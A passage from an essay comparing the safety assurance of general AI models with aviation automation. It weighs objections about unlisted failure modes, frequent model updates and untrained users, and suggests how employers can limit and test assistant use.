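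Critics of the analogy can object that nobody can list all the ways a general model might fail. Engineers could name the four conditions that made the Turkish Airlines autothrottle close the thrust levers, but a model may fail because of the wording of a question. One reply is that aviation's lists were incomplete too, and investigators extended them after each accident. This reply supports restricting how models are used and reporting their failures, but not anything like the one-in-a-billion standard, which requires engineers to calculate failure rates in advance. The objection therefore stands where a single wrong answer could kill many people.

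Models also change often, so a study of last year's version may have little bearing on this year's. Fast updates help: Tesla could reach nearly all its cars, while about 1,200 older Boeing 737s had flown for years without a known software fix. But each update can invalidate what users have learned about the system's weaknesses. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who began with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. An organization can keep using one version until it has repeated its tests on the next, much as regulators insist on models that don't learn in flight.

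The last objection is that most users have no training, which removes one of the main safeguards and makes the others more necessary. Offering a course may not be enough, since the physicians in the trial with planted errors had all taken one. But the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can tell whether the course helped. An employer has other options that aren't available for someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain. It can choose which tasks staff use the assistant for, record how often they override it and, as Sánchez proposes, regularly test how well they work with and without it.
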